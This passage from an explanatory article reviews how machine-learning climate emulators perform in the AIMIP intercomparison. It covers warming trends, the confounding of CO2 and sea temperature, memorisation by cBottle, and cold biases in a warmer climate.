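In a separate test, all six edited runs stayed within broad temperature limits for 20 years, while no unedited run did so for more than four. However, the researchers chose the limits after seeing the runs, and a run can stay within them and still simulate the climate poorly. One version was about 11 °C too cold at 50 hPa, roughly 20 km up, by its tenth year.

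The DLESyM edit reduced the global error in near-surface temperature by 35 to 38 percent. But the edited runs failed 9 to 26 of 80 climate checks, most of which tested whether the seasonal cycle had become less accurate.

The study also shows that a model's behavior over a single step is a poor guide to its behavior over a long run. The researchers measured how changes to ACE2's weights affected a six-hour forecast and used the results to make 41 predictions about year-long runs, of which only 12 were correct.

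### Eight models in the same experiment

AIMIP, the AI Model Intercomparison Project, copies a test that climate scientists have used for physics-based models since 1989. Henn and colleagues asked each team to train on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2014 and then simulate October 1978 to December 2024 five times. The last ten years were the test period. All models received the observed sea temperatures, sea ice and sunlight, but not CO2. It rises so steadily that a network can infer the date from it and learn when individual events, such as major El Niños, happened.

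The comparison has five parts: long-term averages, trends, the response to El Niño, day-to-day variability, and two extra simulations with the whole ocean surface 2 or 4 °C warmer. Most of the models had long-term averages closer to ERA5 than those of GFDL-CM4, the physics-based model used for comparison, but they have an advantage here because they trained on ERA5. Most also had slightly smaller errors than GFDL-CM4 in their response to El Niño. Their day-to-day variability was typically 2 to 10 percent too low, except for rainfall.

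The trends and the warm-ocean simulations separated the models much more clearly. Physics-based models show that land should warm more than the sea.

| Model | How it makes its weather | Warming in 2015–2024 | Land under a warmer ocean |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralGCM (two versions) | Physics solver with learned parts | Realistic | Warms more than the sea |
| DLESyM (with observed sea temperatures) | Six-hourly forecasts | Realistic | Warms more than the sea |
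| ArchesWeather, ArchesWeatherGen | Forecasts of daily averages | Realistic | Warms, but without the extra warming |
| ACE2.1 (a version of ACE2 without CO2) | Six-hour steps | Too weak | Cools |
| cBottle | Separate random samples | Too weak | Cools |
| MD-1.5 | One-month steps | Too weak | Cools |

The same three models missed the recent warming and cooled the land, so a weak past trend is a useful warning sign. The ArchesWeather models show that a realistic past trend is a less reliable sign that a model is sound.

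There are two reasons for some caution about DLESyM's good result. Its training data run to June 2016, so they overlap the test period by a year and a half. The model also needs a sea temperature at every grid point, so values over the continents are filled in from the nearest oceans. The warm-ocean simulations raised these filled-in values too. DLESyM learned to give them little weight, but some of its land warming may still come directly from them.

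cBottle can't blow up, because it has no rollout. It is a diffusion model that draws each weather map from the sea temperatures and the date, without using the previous map. Yet its response to a warmer ocean is among the least realistic, so avoiding the feedback of errors doesn't solve the problem of an unfamiliar climate.

### The right trend for the wrong reason

Baxter and colleagues examined trends in the AIMIP runs. Between 1981 and 2014, land warmed by 0.96 °C in ERA5. Physics-based models that received the observed sea temperatures simulated a warming of 0.63 to 1.06 °C, while the AIMIP results ranged from a cooling of 0.28 °C to a warming of 1.18 °C. Temperature and humidity trends varied two to six times as much among the AIMIP models as among the physics-based models.

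Even a correct trend may have the wrong cause. When the physics-based models ran with CO2 and other outside influences fixed at their pre-industrial levels, land still warmed by 0.60 °C on average, compared with 0.90 °C in the normal runs. Most of the warming over land therefore comes from the sea. Baxter and colleagues repeated the experiment with the original ACE2, which does receive CO2. With CO2 fixed, land no longer warmed in ACE2, even though the sea still did.

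ERA5 can't correct this mistake, because the sea and CO2 rose together throughout the record. Suppose the land temperature is

$$T = aS + bG,$$

where $S$ stands for the warming of the sea, $G$ for CO2 and the other outside influences, and both rise from 0 to 1 over the period. The historical trend fixes only the sum $a+b$.

| What the model has learned | Both rise | Only the sea warms | Only $G$ rises |
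|---|---|---|---|
| $a=0.6,\ b=0.3$ (physics-based models) | 0.9 °C | 0.6 °C | 0.3 °C |
| $a=0,\ b=0.9$ (close to ACE2) | 0.9 °C | 0 °C | 0.9 °C |
| $a=0.9,\ b=0$ (a model without CO2) | 0.9 °C | 0.9 °C | 0 °C |

All three fit the past equally well but disagree as soon as the two influences separate.

The effect of CO2 is also hard to see over a single step. Pantiukhin and colleagues found that changing the CO2 value barely altered a six-hour ACE2 forecast. But in a long run of the version trained on physics-based output, holding CO2 fixed removed about 86 percent of the trend in the 500 hPa height.

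Removing CO2 from a network's inputs does not necessarily make it learn to use sea temperatures instead. *Variable Masking for Climate Emulation in ACE* (2026) reports that ACE2.1 does not properly learn the warming trend from sea temperatures, and warns that using sea temperatures carries the same risk as using CO2, though to a lesser degree.

The stratosphere is another example. Rising CO2 and the loss of ozone have cooled it in recent decades. Most AIMIP models reproduce this cooling, although they receive neither CO2 nor ozone as an input. They have probably learned that the stratosphere is cooler when the sea is warmer, which was true in the training years even though the warmer sea didn't cause the cooling.

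The clearest case of memorisation comes from cBottle. High above the equator, the wind switches between easterly and westerly in a cycle that lasts a little over two years and isn't controlled by sea temperatures. cBottle's simulated wind had a correlation of 0.98 with the real wind from 1980 to 2014, but $-0.1$ from 2015 to 2024. The model generates each map without using the previous one, so it can't continue the cycle. Baxter and colleagues conclude that it matched the pattern of sea temperatures to one in its training data and reproduced the wind that went with it.

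### Cold bias in a warmer climate

A model that has learned only the past climate should be too cold in a warmer one, and most of the AIMIP models were too cold in 2015–2024. Over land, ACE2.1, cBottle and MD-1.5 were 0.85 to 1.1 °C too cold. cBottle provides the best evidence, because its land temperatures were only 0.04 °C too low in the training years. Each of its maps is a separate sample, so accumulated error can't explain the larger bias in the later period. cBottle still followed the differences between years well, but its average was too cold.

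A cold bias can also have a different cause. Rackow and colleagues found that Pangu-Weather's ten-day forecasts cool by about 0.03 °C a day, both for 2023 and for 1955. If the forecasts simply drifted towards the climate of the network's training years, those for 1955, a colder year, should have warmed.

Pantiukhin and colleagues traced much of the cooling to blurring. Pangu-Weather cooled more when it started from its own smooth forecast than when it started from ERA5 maps for the same day. Smoothing the ERA5 maps first reproduced most of this extra cooling. In this model, the loss of fine detail leads to a temperature error over the whole globe.

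The warm-ocean simulations test an emulator in a much warmer climate than that of the past decade. They warm the sea surface by 2 or 4 °C, roughly 6 or 12 times the warming of about 0.35 °C that the ERA5 trends imply between 1981 and 2014. Nobody has observed such a climate, so the expected results have to come from physics-based models. Henn and colleagues point out that an emulator that does poorly in these simulations can still be useful for the climate of recent decades.

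A steady thousand-year run under repeating conditions, like ACE2's, shows that a model has a stable $C(F)$ for one choice of $F$, but it gives no information about $\Delta C$. Gavin Schmidt (2026), in *AI and climate modeling update*, argues that emulators learn correlations and rely on them persisting. If the ocean suddenly becomes warmer, a network that has learned to predict little change from one step to the next may fail to warm up as a physics-based model would. Schmidt thinks no emulator is a real climate model yet.

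One remedy is to train on simulations in which the influences vary separately. Clark and colleagues, cited by Baxter and colleagues, trained an emulator on physics-based simulations in which CO2 was not tied to time. Its near-surface temperatures then responded more realistically to each influence. Schmidt describes a related proposal to train on ocean temperatures that vary almost at random, so that a network can tell causes from coincidences. Neither method works with ERA5 alone, because the real atmosphere has only one history. The emulator would have to learn from a physics-based model, and would probably learn that model's errors too.
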